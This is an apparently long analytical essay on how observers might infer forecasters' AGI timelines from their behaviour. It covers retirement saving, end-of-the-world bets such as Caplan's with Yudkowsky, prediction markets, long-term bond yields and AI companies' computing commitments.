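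Yudkowsky had warned against a careless version of this reasoning, in which people assume something convenient because otherwise they are doomed. In his experience, they go on to make more such assumptions. If a planner makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the plan is for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Ladish agrees that this is a danger, but separates such "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right in any future where people survive. An observer reading the plan would have trouble telling which kind of assumption it makes. Yudkowsky's warning gives some reason to think his own plans stay closer to his forecast than those of a person who plays to their outs.

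The post *When you plan according to your AI timelines* gives a 70% chance that AGI will arrive in less than twenty years, which implies a median between eleven and twelve years away if the hazard rate is constant. But its author plans research strategy around a date about thirty years away, because if people do manage to build AGI safely, it will probably be because they first secured more time, through international agreement or with the help of a more limited AI. The work remains urgent, since somebody has to secure that time.

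A commenter thought this was still the wrong future to plan for. If humanity survives comfortably, one person's efforts probably weren't needed, so planners should concentrate on futures where it barely survives. The logistic curve implies the same, and the date to plan for could be less or more than thirty years away.

The author keeps a list of things to do before dying, based on the lifespan expected in the median future, with no allowance for success. The research plan would lead an observer to infer a date about thirty years away, while the list would suggest a much earlier one. The list is closer to what the author believes, because wanting to see something before dying doesn't depend on whether the author can change the outcome.

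## Reading one person's timeline from statements, savings and bets

A pension, a bet or a list of things to do before dying is worth the same to its owner whether or not the owner's work can change the future. Leverage should therefore distort private decisions less than career decisions. But observers who try to infer one person's timeline usually also draw on what that person has said, and the attempts to infer Yudkowsky's rest mostly on his statements.

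### Two medians for Yudkowsky

One commenter on the forum LessWrong took Yudkowsky's 2021 phrase "well before 2050" as a clear prediction that implied a median of 2045 at the latest, and more likely about 2040. Another replied that Yudkowsky's disagreement with Cotra would then be small, since her report gave roughly a 25% chance by 2040 and he would only be raising it to 50%.

A different commenter added three later pieces of evidence and arrived at 2029:

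- In December 2022 Yudkowsky guessed on Twitter that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI, and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A child born in 2023 would start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029.
- In a March 2023 article calling for a shutdown of AI development, he wrote of the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she won't get a chance to grow up. The commenter took this to mean a date before about 2035.
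- On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, he had bet at prices of up to 40% that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030.

The commenter allowed for a very wide range on both sides of 2029 and called the result an estimate from outward behaviour. But only the Manifold bets are behaviour, and the forecaster placed them without risking real money. The other evidence consists of vague remarks. "A fair chance" could mean 50% or 80%, and the tweet was meant to convey that AGI would take surprisingly long. If he would not have bought above 40%, the bets alone imply that his median date for extinction was after 2030.

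Extinction is also a different event from AGI. If Yudkowsky gave extinction by 2030 a 40% chance, and thought AGI had an 80% chance of killing everyone almost at once, he must have given AGI by 2030 a 50% chance (0.40/0.80). If he thought AGI was 95% likely to kill everyone, the figure falls to 42% and his median for AGI moves past 2030. If he expected a two-year delay between the two events, the median moves earlier again. The evidence doesn't show which of these he believed. His well-known pessimism doesn't help either because, as another commenter pointed out, claiming that humanity is doomed doesn't mean claiming it will happen within seven years.

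Both 2040 and 2029 could be roughly right. The 2040 estimate is of what the forecaster thought in 2021, while most of the evidence for 2029 comes from after the release of ChatGPT, when many people's timelines shortened. The commenter who reached 2029 pooled remarks from different years as though the forecaster had held one view throughout.

### People who don't save for retirement

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he puts no money into his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), reported a similar rationale from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks expected full automation, if people were still around. *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* (Tangermann) overstated this as an expectation that humanity would be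 gone by the time he retired.

In October 2026, Soares told a podcast that he saw a chance of more than 50% "that we don't have a decade", according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. But he had stopped contributing about ten years earlier, so that forecast can't be why he stopped. He left Google for MIRI in 2014, and Americans can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so the job change alone would explain why he stopped. His expectations may explain why he never started saving somewhere else. An observer in 2016 who inferred from his idle account that he expected the world to last ten more years would have put the end at about 2026.

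Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reported in Fortune that Musk told people in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He expects AI and robots to produce such abundance that savings won't matter. When he repeated the advice in October, Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless’* pointed out that his readers don't have a trillion dollars to fall back on.

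The LessWrong post *Rational retirement plans* combines the two reasons for not saving. If superintelligence destroys humanity, the savings are wasted, and if it goes well, a dollar will buy so much that having more hardly matters. A third group expects AI to upend the job market. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described people for whom both college and 401(k)s felt pointless. The decision not to save therefore shows, at most, that a person expects something to make savings useless.

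It does depend on when they expect it, and a simple model shows how loosely. Suppose savings earn 4% a year after inflation, and a woman thinks there is a constant hazard rate for whatever would make them useless. Let T be the number of years until she retires, S the chance that her savings will still be useful then, and *v* the value to her of an extra dollar in retirement, compared with an extra dollar now. She should save the next dollar if

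S × *v* × 1.04^T > 1

The table gives the median wait below which she should stop saving.

| An extra dollar in retirement is worth | 30 years from retirement | 10 years from retirement |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 17.7 years | 17.7 years |
| Twice as much | 11.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Five times as much | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |

Someone with no savings belongs near the bottom of the table, because a little money in old age would make a great difference to her. A rich or impatient person may not fit anywhere in it. If she values a retirement dollar at a quarter of a present one, she won't save for thirty years ahead even if she is certain that AI will change nothing. Knowing only that a woman of 35 doesn't save, an observer can't tell whether she expects upheaval within seven years or is already well off.

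The model also leaves out ways in which AI could make saving more useful. A column in Singapore's main newspaper, The Straits Times' *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, argues that if AI cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. (Some economic models likewise predict that people who expect AGI will save more.)

### Six researchers and their pensions

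In November 2026, Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how their fears affected their finances. The table is based on Mint's summary, *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, with some details from *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish report on the same interviews in Dagens PS.

| Researcher | Stated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
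| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, much of it in the next 2–20 years | Still plans for retirement |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Doesn't save |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more than before |
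| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Hasn't changed his plans |

Nobody could work out the middle column from the last one. Yampolskiy and Soares may even expect extinction at about the same time, yet one saves all he can and the other saves nothing. At a constant hazard rate, a 99.9% chance within a century works out at 6.7% a year, with a median of ten years.

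Yampolskiy explains that a 0.1% chance of survival remains, and that if he does survive he would rather not be poor. The 0.1% is the chance he gives humanity of lasting a hundred years. At the same hazard rate, its chance of lasting twenty years is about 25%, which is more relevant to a pension and would have made his case stronger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You can’t really bet on doom* likewise recommends planning for the outcomes in which one survives, and saving even if there is a 95% chance that the universe disappears overnight.

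Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will leave him unable to earn a living. He keeps about half his investments in broad index funds and has put some of the rest into companies that would profit from AI, such as the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix. If AI turns out not to matter much, he will lose money on those shares but will have years of wages to make up the loss. His choice of investments is better evidence of his beliefs than the amount he saves, since plenty of people save a lot without thinking about AI.

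Other people's expectations also affect how a person plans. *You can't really bet on doom* retells a story by the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer scientist who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity in ten years or so. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education. He dodged the question, and Bloom suspected that the man's views had no effect on how he lived. The post attributes most such cases to conformity. There is an established way to prepare for an ordinary future but none for doom, and a person who wants a policymaker to listen has to avoid looking like a crank. At an organisation like MIRI, the social pressure may be the opposite, and someone with a carefully planned pension might have to justify it to colleagues.

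### A bet that the doubter pays in advance

In a bet on human extinction, the doubter pays at the start, because nobody could spend winnings after extinction. The believer pays back a larger sum if humanity is still alive at the deadline.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. AGI could arrive in 2028 and do enormous damage without meeting Yudkowsky's winning condition, so any probability an observer infers from the bet is only a lower limit on Yudkowsky's probability of AGI before 2030.

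Suppose Yudkowsky is risk-neutral, which means that he cares only about the average amount he wins or loses, and that he discounts future money at a real interest rate *i*. Let *q* be his probability that he wins. The $100 is his either way, and with probability 1 − *q* he owes $200 thirteen years later. The bet is worth taking if

100 ≥ 200(1 − *q*)/(1 + *i*)¹³, so *q* ≥ 1 − (1 + *i*)¹³/2

| Real interest rate | Lowest probability of doom by 2030 that justifies the bet |
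|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

The Astral Codex Ten review *Biological Anchors* reads the bet as 50–50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously", which matches the top row. Caplan's own reading matches the bottom row. He said he was primarily betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without Yudkowsky's help.

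Under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, since nobody has to pay back a mortgage after the world ends either. His question undermines the whole table, because the formula fits only someone who has no other way to move money between 2017 and 2030. If Yudkowsky had savings that earned 2%, he could have spent $100 of them in 2017 and been $129 poorer in 2030, instead of $200. That would have been better than betting, however likely he thought doom was, because he loses nothing either way if everyone dies. But if his only other source of cash had been a credit card at 15%, Caplan's money would have been a bargain even if he thought doom was impossible.

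Yudkowsky gave a non-financial motive for the bet in the comments. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. He asked to bet on the end of the world in order to exploit Caplan's winning streak and his own losing one, and the terms required Caplan to mention this when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He also made a remark that is probably better evidence of his timeline than the $100 stake. He wrote that people might draw conclusions from the fact that, while he was joking about what to ask for, survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably request.

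One reader of the post described an older bet with no deadline. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept if he gives that outcome less than a 1% chance. He might think it that unlikely because he is almost sure that such an AI would destroy the world, but a person who thought nobody would ever build one could take the same side of the bet, so an observer can't infer a timeline from it.

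Caplan found a second taker nine years after the first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has paid Greg Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. The term is less than four years. At an interest rate of 2%, the formula gives a probability of doom of at least 46%, and interest alone could justify the deal for Colburn only at a real rate of about 19% or more. Cheap credit is therefore much less likely to explain Colburn's side of the bet than to explain an ordinary loan, although $250 is still a small amount to pay to make a public point.

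Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. But large loans are harder to justify than small ones, because each extra dollar spent brings less enjoyment and, if the world survives, repaying it from an ordinary salary will hurt. If repaying a dollar hurts twice as much as spending an extra dollar pleases, a loan on Colburn's terms makes sense only for someone who thinks doom is at least 73% likely. None of the six researchers in the table stated a risk that high for the years before 2030.

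A bet can also cover AGI that doesn't kill everyone. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but hasn't decided whether for better or worse, so the bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* pays Karnofsky $5,000 if either happens by the end of 2044. This bet also has the problem of state-dependent utility, because the money might be trivial to him after a boom and useless after a collapse.

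### Prices on extinction

Prediction markets on extinction don't pay anyone in advance, as Caplan did. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana. A reader replied that many of the traders can't benefit if their "yes" shares pay out, so the prices amount to "mana-weighted polls". Yudkowsky's purchases at up to 40% are more like answers to such a poll than bets. A commenter on *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement* doubts that a market on extinction before 2030 can show what its traders believe on average.

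People who bet on survival also have little to gain. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that they must tie up their stake for years when they could earn more elsewhere. Manifold has offered interest-free loans that reduce this problem, but it would remain in full in a real-money market.

Suppose that at the end of 2026, traders can bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity by the end of 2040. A "no" ticket pays $1 if people survive. A trader who can earn 4% a year in a savings account needs only 58 cents today to have $1 by then. Her savings and the ticket are both useless if everyone dies, so her probability of extinction doesn't affect which she prefers. She will buy "no" only if it costs less than 58 cents, so "yes" must cost more than 42 cents. A price of about 42 cents for "yes" could therefore persist even if every trader on the "no" side thought extinction was impossible. The people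 who buy "yes" must want to make a point or hope to resell the ticket when others become more frightened, in which case they are forecasting opinion.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which would be worth most in a disaster that some people survive. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* accepts that this could help but argues that a bigger problem is that people are irrational about such risks and a market can do little to correct this.

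### What makes an act informative

An act is stronger evidence of a short timeline the more often people with short timelines do it compared with everyone else. Suppose 60% of people who expect AGI soon don't save for retirement, compared with 40% of everyone else. If an observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to belong to either group and then learns that she doesn't save, the observer should raise the chance that she expects AGI soon from 50% to 60%.

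Suppose 5% of people who expect AGI soon would take out a large loan on Colburn's terms, but only 0.1% of everyone else would. If the stranger takes the loan, the observer's probability that she expects AGI soon should rise to 98%. If she doesn't, it should fall only to 49%, because nearly everyone in both groups would refuse. For the same reason, Caplan's failure to find doomers with enormous debts is weak evidence that they are insincere.

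The act has to involve a real sacrifice, or it may be a joke or a gesture, as the $100 bet largely was. It also has to depend on when the person expects AGI. Krueger has made a sacrifice by turning down lucrative jobs in the AI industry, but someone who thought the industry was dangerous might refuse to work there whether AGI was three years away or thirty. He has also chosen not to have children, which is a larger sacrifice and depends more on the date, but people make that choice for so many other reasons that an observer would learn little from it without his explanation.

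An observer could estimate a date for someone like Colburn by offering her the same bet with several deadlines. The sums would have to matter to her, and the observer would first have to check that she had no cheaper way to borrow. If she refused to repay double in 2028 or 2030 but agreed to do so in 2033, her median date for extinction would probably be in the early 2030s. Her median for AGI would be earlier if she expected a delay between the two, and could be much earlier if she thought people might well survive AGI.

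## Reading timelines from interest rates and company spending

Caplan's end-of-the-world bets were loans, and the bond market prices much the same trade on a far larger scale. Buying a thirty-year government bond is a form of saving, so expecting extinction or abundance is a reason not to buy one, just as it is a reason not to pay into a pension. Investors who expected either would demand a high return before lending.

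In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. They developed the argument later that year in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

### Why abundance and extinction both raise rates

Suppose a woman can lend a dollar today and get back 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. Lending costs her whatever an extra dollar is worth to her now, u′(c₀). The repayment is worth (1 + *r*)u′(c₁), but she discounts it for her impatience, ρ, and for the chance *x* that humanity dies out before she gets it. She keeps lending until the cost and the benefit are equal:

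u′(c₀) = (1 − *x*)(1 + *r*)u′(c₁)/(1 + ρ)

An extra dollar is worth less to a person who already has more. Economists usually assume that when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about σ%, so σ measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, then for small numbers the equation becomes

*r* ≈ ρ + *x* + σ*g*

Without the *x* term, this is the Ramsey rule. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and σ = 1, the real rate is 3%. Adding a 3% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 6%. Without that risk, the rate would be 31% if everyone were certain of 30% growth, which some economists think full automation could produce.

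Nobody is certain when AGI will arrive, so consider a lender who thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years. To keep the calculation simple, suppose again that savings are useless once it arrives. At 3%, a dollar grows to $2.43 in thirty years. She has only a 50% chance of being able to use that money, so she will want $4.85, which requires a rate of 5.4%. The table gives the rates for other medians, assuming a constant hazard rate.

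| Median wait for AGI | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| AGI never arrives | 3.0% |
| 60 years | 4.2% |
| 30 years | 5.4% |
| 20 years | 6.6% |
| 10 years | 10.4% |
| 5 years | 18.3% |

Chow and colleagues used a fuller model, in which money keeps some of its value in the first years of a boom. A ten-year median adds 6.5 percentage points to their thirty-year rate and a five-year median adds 13, slightly less than in the table. The rate in their model is almost the same whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. With a version of Cotra's timelines, raising the share of AGI futures that end in extinction from 0% to 100% only raises the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. In this model, an observer of interest rates therefore has little need to know how dangerous investors think AGI would be, unlike an observer of career plans, who had to know this about each planner.

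### Where rates have been

Yields on US inflation-linked bonds, known as TIPS, are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates. At the end of 2022 the thirty-year yield was 1.6%. The model implied a yield of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's timelines. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, and did not seem to give high odds to transformative AI even within thirty to fifty. Either AGI was probably far off, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

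The evidence linking growth to interest rates is reasonable but limited. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates came before faster growth over the following ten to twenty years. Chow and colleagues added surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, where higher expected growth also went with higher rates. But none of these countries expected growth anywhere near 30%. The evidence on extinction is weaker, because it comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a treatment for AIDS became available. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

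The paper was revised again in June 2026, and rates have risen a good deal since its first version. The thirty-year real yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports the highest yield at an auction of these bonds since October 2001. By 23 November the yield had reached 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German report for investors.

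Few people who follow bonds attribute the rise to AGI. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, blames fear of inflation and the amount of new government debt, and the German report cites investors' expectation that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate in December. In March, when the yield was 2.75%, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that he thought it was within historical norms and far from what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. He also said that AI companies were borrowing so much to build data centres that they were probably pushing rates up. In that case, a few companies with short timelines could raise the rate even if no one else shared their views.

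To infer a median from a yield of 3.19%, an observer has to know what the yield would be if nobody expected AGI. The table uses the same simple rule as before.

| Yield without any prospect of AGI | Implied median wait |
|---|---|
| −0.6%, as at the end of 2021 | 19 years |
| 1.0% | 32 years |
| 1.6%, as at the end of 2022 | 45 years |
| 2.8%, as in the model | about 180 years |

Nobody can observe the yield without AGI, shown in the table's left-hand column. *What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural real rate in advanced economies by about five percentage points in half a century, which is more than the table's whole range. But to get a median of ten years, the yield without AGI would have to be about −3.7%, so if the model is right, investors still don't expect AGI within a decade.

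### When good news about AI lowered rates

If the model is right, an impressive new AI system should also push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields fell instead. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates (an early version covered 15 releases) from November 2022 to December 2025, for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Around these dates, yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

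They used Metaculus, a site where people post forecasts, to judge whether each release pointed to faster or slower progress than expected. The median date for a general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and the change around the second was too small to distinguish from chance. They also compared the releases with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates, and with other events that move markets, such as Federal Reserve meetings. The result is strongest in the fifteen trading days on either side of a release and weaker over longer periods.

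In a simple model like the one above, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. The average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have had to put the yearly chance of such an event at 2.9% or more in 2022, which implies a median wait of 23 years or less, and then lose nearly all of that belief during three years of rapid progress in AI. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

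They also showed that a change in the chance of extinction can't fully explain the change in bond prices. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would be equally useless if humanity were extinct by then. If only the chance of extinction had changed, the ratio of their prices would have stayed the same, but for longer bonds it changed.

Other explanations for the fall in yields are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. AI may shift wealth to people who save most of their gains and want safe assets. It may also make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment firm PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs.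 Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around the release of models whose weights the company keeps private and rise around the release of models that anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will control AI as well as how good it is.

Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, but when yields fall after a release, an observer can't tell whether investors now expect more or less from AI.

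### Who gets the money

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who either becomes rich or dies. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, instead models households that compete for the gains. When AI arrives in this model, it takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour is proportional to (*k*/*K*)^λ, where *k* is its wealth at that moment and *K* is average wealth. If λ = 0, every household gets the same share, so there is nothing to compete for. If λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour.

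Households then have a reason to save as much as they can before AI arrives, but since they all do it, none gets ahead of the others. In the model, this saving lowers the return that capital earns in production, but interest rates still rise, because a share in a factory brings a claim on future AI labour and a bond doesn't. Suppose capital earns 3%, AI has a 5% chance of arriving next year, and each dollar of capital would then bring AI labour worth two of today's dollars. The claim is worth 10 cents per dollar of capital, so a bond has to pay about 13% to compete. With timelines based on Cotra and Metaculus, and λ = 1, one-year rates are 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition between households.

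Nobody has seen such rates, so either investors don't hold those timelines or they don't expect wealth to decide who gets the gains. A second paper by Maresca makes it harder to choose between these explanations. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most work can push the rate on safe bonds to near zero even while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few shares, and they will want to save if they expect AI to take their wages. The financial news site Blockworks quotes Maresca saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If so, the range runs from near zero to 16%, and nearly any interest rate is compatible with investors expecting AGI.

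Another objection, from Decker (2025) in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* on the blog Marginal Revolution, is that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI leads to new goods that people want very much, an extra dollar may be worth more in the future than it is now. For example, a 60-year-old who expects a treatment for ageing in 2045 has an excellent reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that the effect of growth on interest rates could be cancelled by new goods, or by envy if people care only about having more than their neighbours, but neither would cancel the effect of expected extinction.

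### Investors with something else on their minds

Low rates would also be no evidence about the date of AGI if investors had never thought about AGI. Chow and colleagues doubt that this could last, because anyone who saw the mistake could make money from it. They estimate that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would be worth $1 trillion to people who had bet against US government bonds. They also mention the economist Armen Alchian, who guessed from share prices in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium. Shares in lithium producers had soared after the first tests were announced, while shares in other metal producers hadn't.

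A lithium investor could expect her profit soon, but someone who bets against thirty-year bonds because of AGI profits only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful, and an ordinary recession could ruin her in the meantime. Even a profit wouldn't prove her right about AGI. Long-term real yields have risen by about 1.6 points since the end of 2022, so a fund whose price falls by 20% when rates rise by one point would have lost roughly a third, before interest. People who followed the post's advice and bet against such a fund have probably done well, but the same bet would have made them as much money if their reason had been government debt.

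The movement of bond yields around AI releases is some evidence that investors think about AI, though not necessarily about AGI. An investor who expects a good decade for software companies and no AGI might also trade bonds when a new model comes out.

### What a price reveals about a probability

Even if investors had studied the question and agreed on the answer, the market price of a bet on AGI would not equal their probability, because the price also depends on how much they would value an extra dollar if AGI arrived. Suppose they all give AGI by 2040 a 30% chance and expect an extra dollar to be worth a tenth as much to them if it arrives as if it doesn't. A ticket that pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived is worth 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 to them, and a ticket that pays $1 if it hasn't is worth 0.70. The first ticket accounts for 0.03/0.73 of the total, so the prices seem to imply a 4% chance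 of AGI. If most investors instead expected AI to leave them poor, making an extra dollar worth three times as much, the same 30% belief would lead to prices that seem to imply 56%.

Economists call such figures risk-neutral or risk-adjusted probabilities. They weight each future by its probability multiplied by the value of money in that future. This is the problem of state-dependent utility again, and it arises even if people's tastes never change, because people will be richer in some futures than in others. This weighting also affects interest rates, because futures with slow growth get more weight than their probability alone would give them. When Chow and colleagues allowed a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, the rise in rates implied by Cotra's timelines shrank from about three percentage points to 2.1.

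In *The Recovery Theorem* (2015), the financial economist Stephen Ross found conditions under which an observer can undo the adjustment and recover investors' real probabilities from prices alone. His method uses the prices that people would pay in different circumstances. In this invented example, every year is either ordinary or a boom, and the table gives today's price of a ticket that pays $1 next year.

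| | Pays if next year is ordinary | Pays if next year is a boom |
|---|---|---|
| This year is ordinary | 0.882 | 0.049 |
| This year is a boom | 0.196 | 0.882 |

In an ordinary year, the risk-adjusted chance of a boom is 0.049/0.931, or 5.3%. Ross assumed that the value of an extra dollar depends only on what kind of year it is. Each price then equals a discount for waiting, times the probability of that kind of year, times the value of an extra dollar in that year relative to now. The probabilities in each row must also add up to 1, so only one solution fits all four prices. In that solution, the discount is 0.98, an extra dollar is worth half as much in a boom as in an ordinary year, and the real chance of a boom after an ordinary year is 0.049/(0.98 × 0.5), or 10%.

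Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman showed in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016) that this depends on changes in the value of money being temporary. Suppose instead that every year has a 10% chance of a boom, and that each boom makes everyone richer and permanently halves the value of an extra dollar. The prices are now 0.882 and 0.049 in both rows, because a boom next year would halve the value of a dollar whether or not there was one this year. Ross's method then gives a dollar the same value in both kinds of year and gives a 5.3% chance of a boom, which is the risk-adjusted figure, not the actual 10%.

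The method is likely to fail for AGI because AGI would presumably change the value of money permanently, and extinction certainly would. The method also needs a price for every kind of future, and no exchange sells real-money contracts on AGI in anything close to the necessary amounts.

### A year too early

Companies that build AI have to order computing capacity a year or more before they use it, and the orders are large enough that ordering the wrong amount would hurt the company. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% sure of getting what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years, and had a hunch it would take only one to three. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power.

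Amodei answered that the revenue might come later than the technology. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and if he assumed this would continue, he could order a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year. But if the growth came a year late, or was fivefold instead of tenfold, the company would go bankrupt.

The risk of bankruptcy raises the chance of demand that a company needs before it should order. Suppose a dollar of computing capacity brings in $3 if demand arrives on time and nothing if it doesn't. The company gains $2 or loses $1, so it should order if it thinks the chance of demand arriving on time is above one third. If a shortfall would also do $3 of damage to the rest of the business, the company gains $2 or loses $4, and the chance has to be above two thirds. A chief executive who thought the chance was 60% would then turn the order down, and an observer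 who ignored the risk of bankruptcy would conclude that the executive thought it was below one third.

Anthropic has still committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November 2026. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. It also made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Some of the loss probably came from having ordered too little computing in advance.

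These figures are good evidence that Anthropic expects much more revenue, but earning that revenue wouldn't require AGI. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than the company now takes in. Over five years, they would come to $179 billion a year, and Alphabet already has more than twice that in revenue. Someone who expected AI to become only an excellent tool for programmers and lawyers could sign the same contracts as someone who expected AGI in 2028.

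A company may also have reasons to order more than its forecast justifies. Its owners can't lose more than they have put in, so suppliers and lenders bear part of the cost if the revenue never comes. It may want to keep scarce chips away from a rival. Or it may think it will survive only if demand grows very fast, and so plan for that case even if it's unlikely. The computing power also helps to build AGI as well as to sell it, so the order could bring the date forward. The company's forecast would then depend partly on its own order, as it did for the laboratory head who could change the chance of AGI.

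Spending across the industry seems to suggest the opposite of what the bond market does. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who find that AI spending by the big US technology firms, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth for the whole economy, with a lot of uncertainty. Both signals could accurately reflect the views of the people behind them. A technology firm may invest because it sees a one-in-four chance of an enormous market, while a pension fund buys bonds in case that market doesn't appear.

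The timing of a company's spending commitments is better evidence of when it expects AGI than their total. If Anthropic would pay far more for computing capacity in 2028 than for the same capacity in 2032, it probably expects demand to jump before the end of 2028, or chips to be scarce until then. If it paid extra for the right to cancel in 2029, it is very unsure what will have happened by then.

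## How closely choices follow stated beliefs

Anyone who infers a forecaster's AGI timeline from choices such as starting a doctorate, paying into a pension or ordering computing capacity assumes that people act on their probabilities. Psychologists and economists have tested this by asking people what they believe and then checking what they do. None of the studies of humans concerns AGI, but they give some idea of how far people's actions can lag behind their beliefs.

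### Working backwards from an act

The statistical method for inferring beliefs from behaviour is inverse planning. The observer first assumes a model of how a person with given beliefs and desires would act, and then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the act:

P(beliefs, desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is what the observer believed beforehand. For the middle term, observers usually assume that people are more likely to choose the better option but don't always choose it. Under the softmax rule, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to e^(β × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option.

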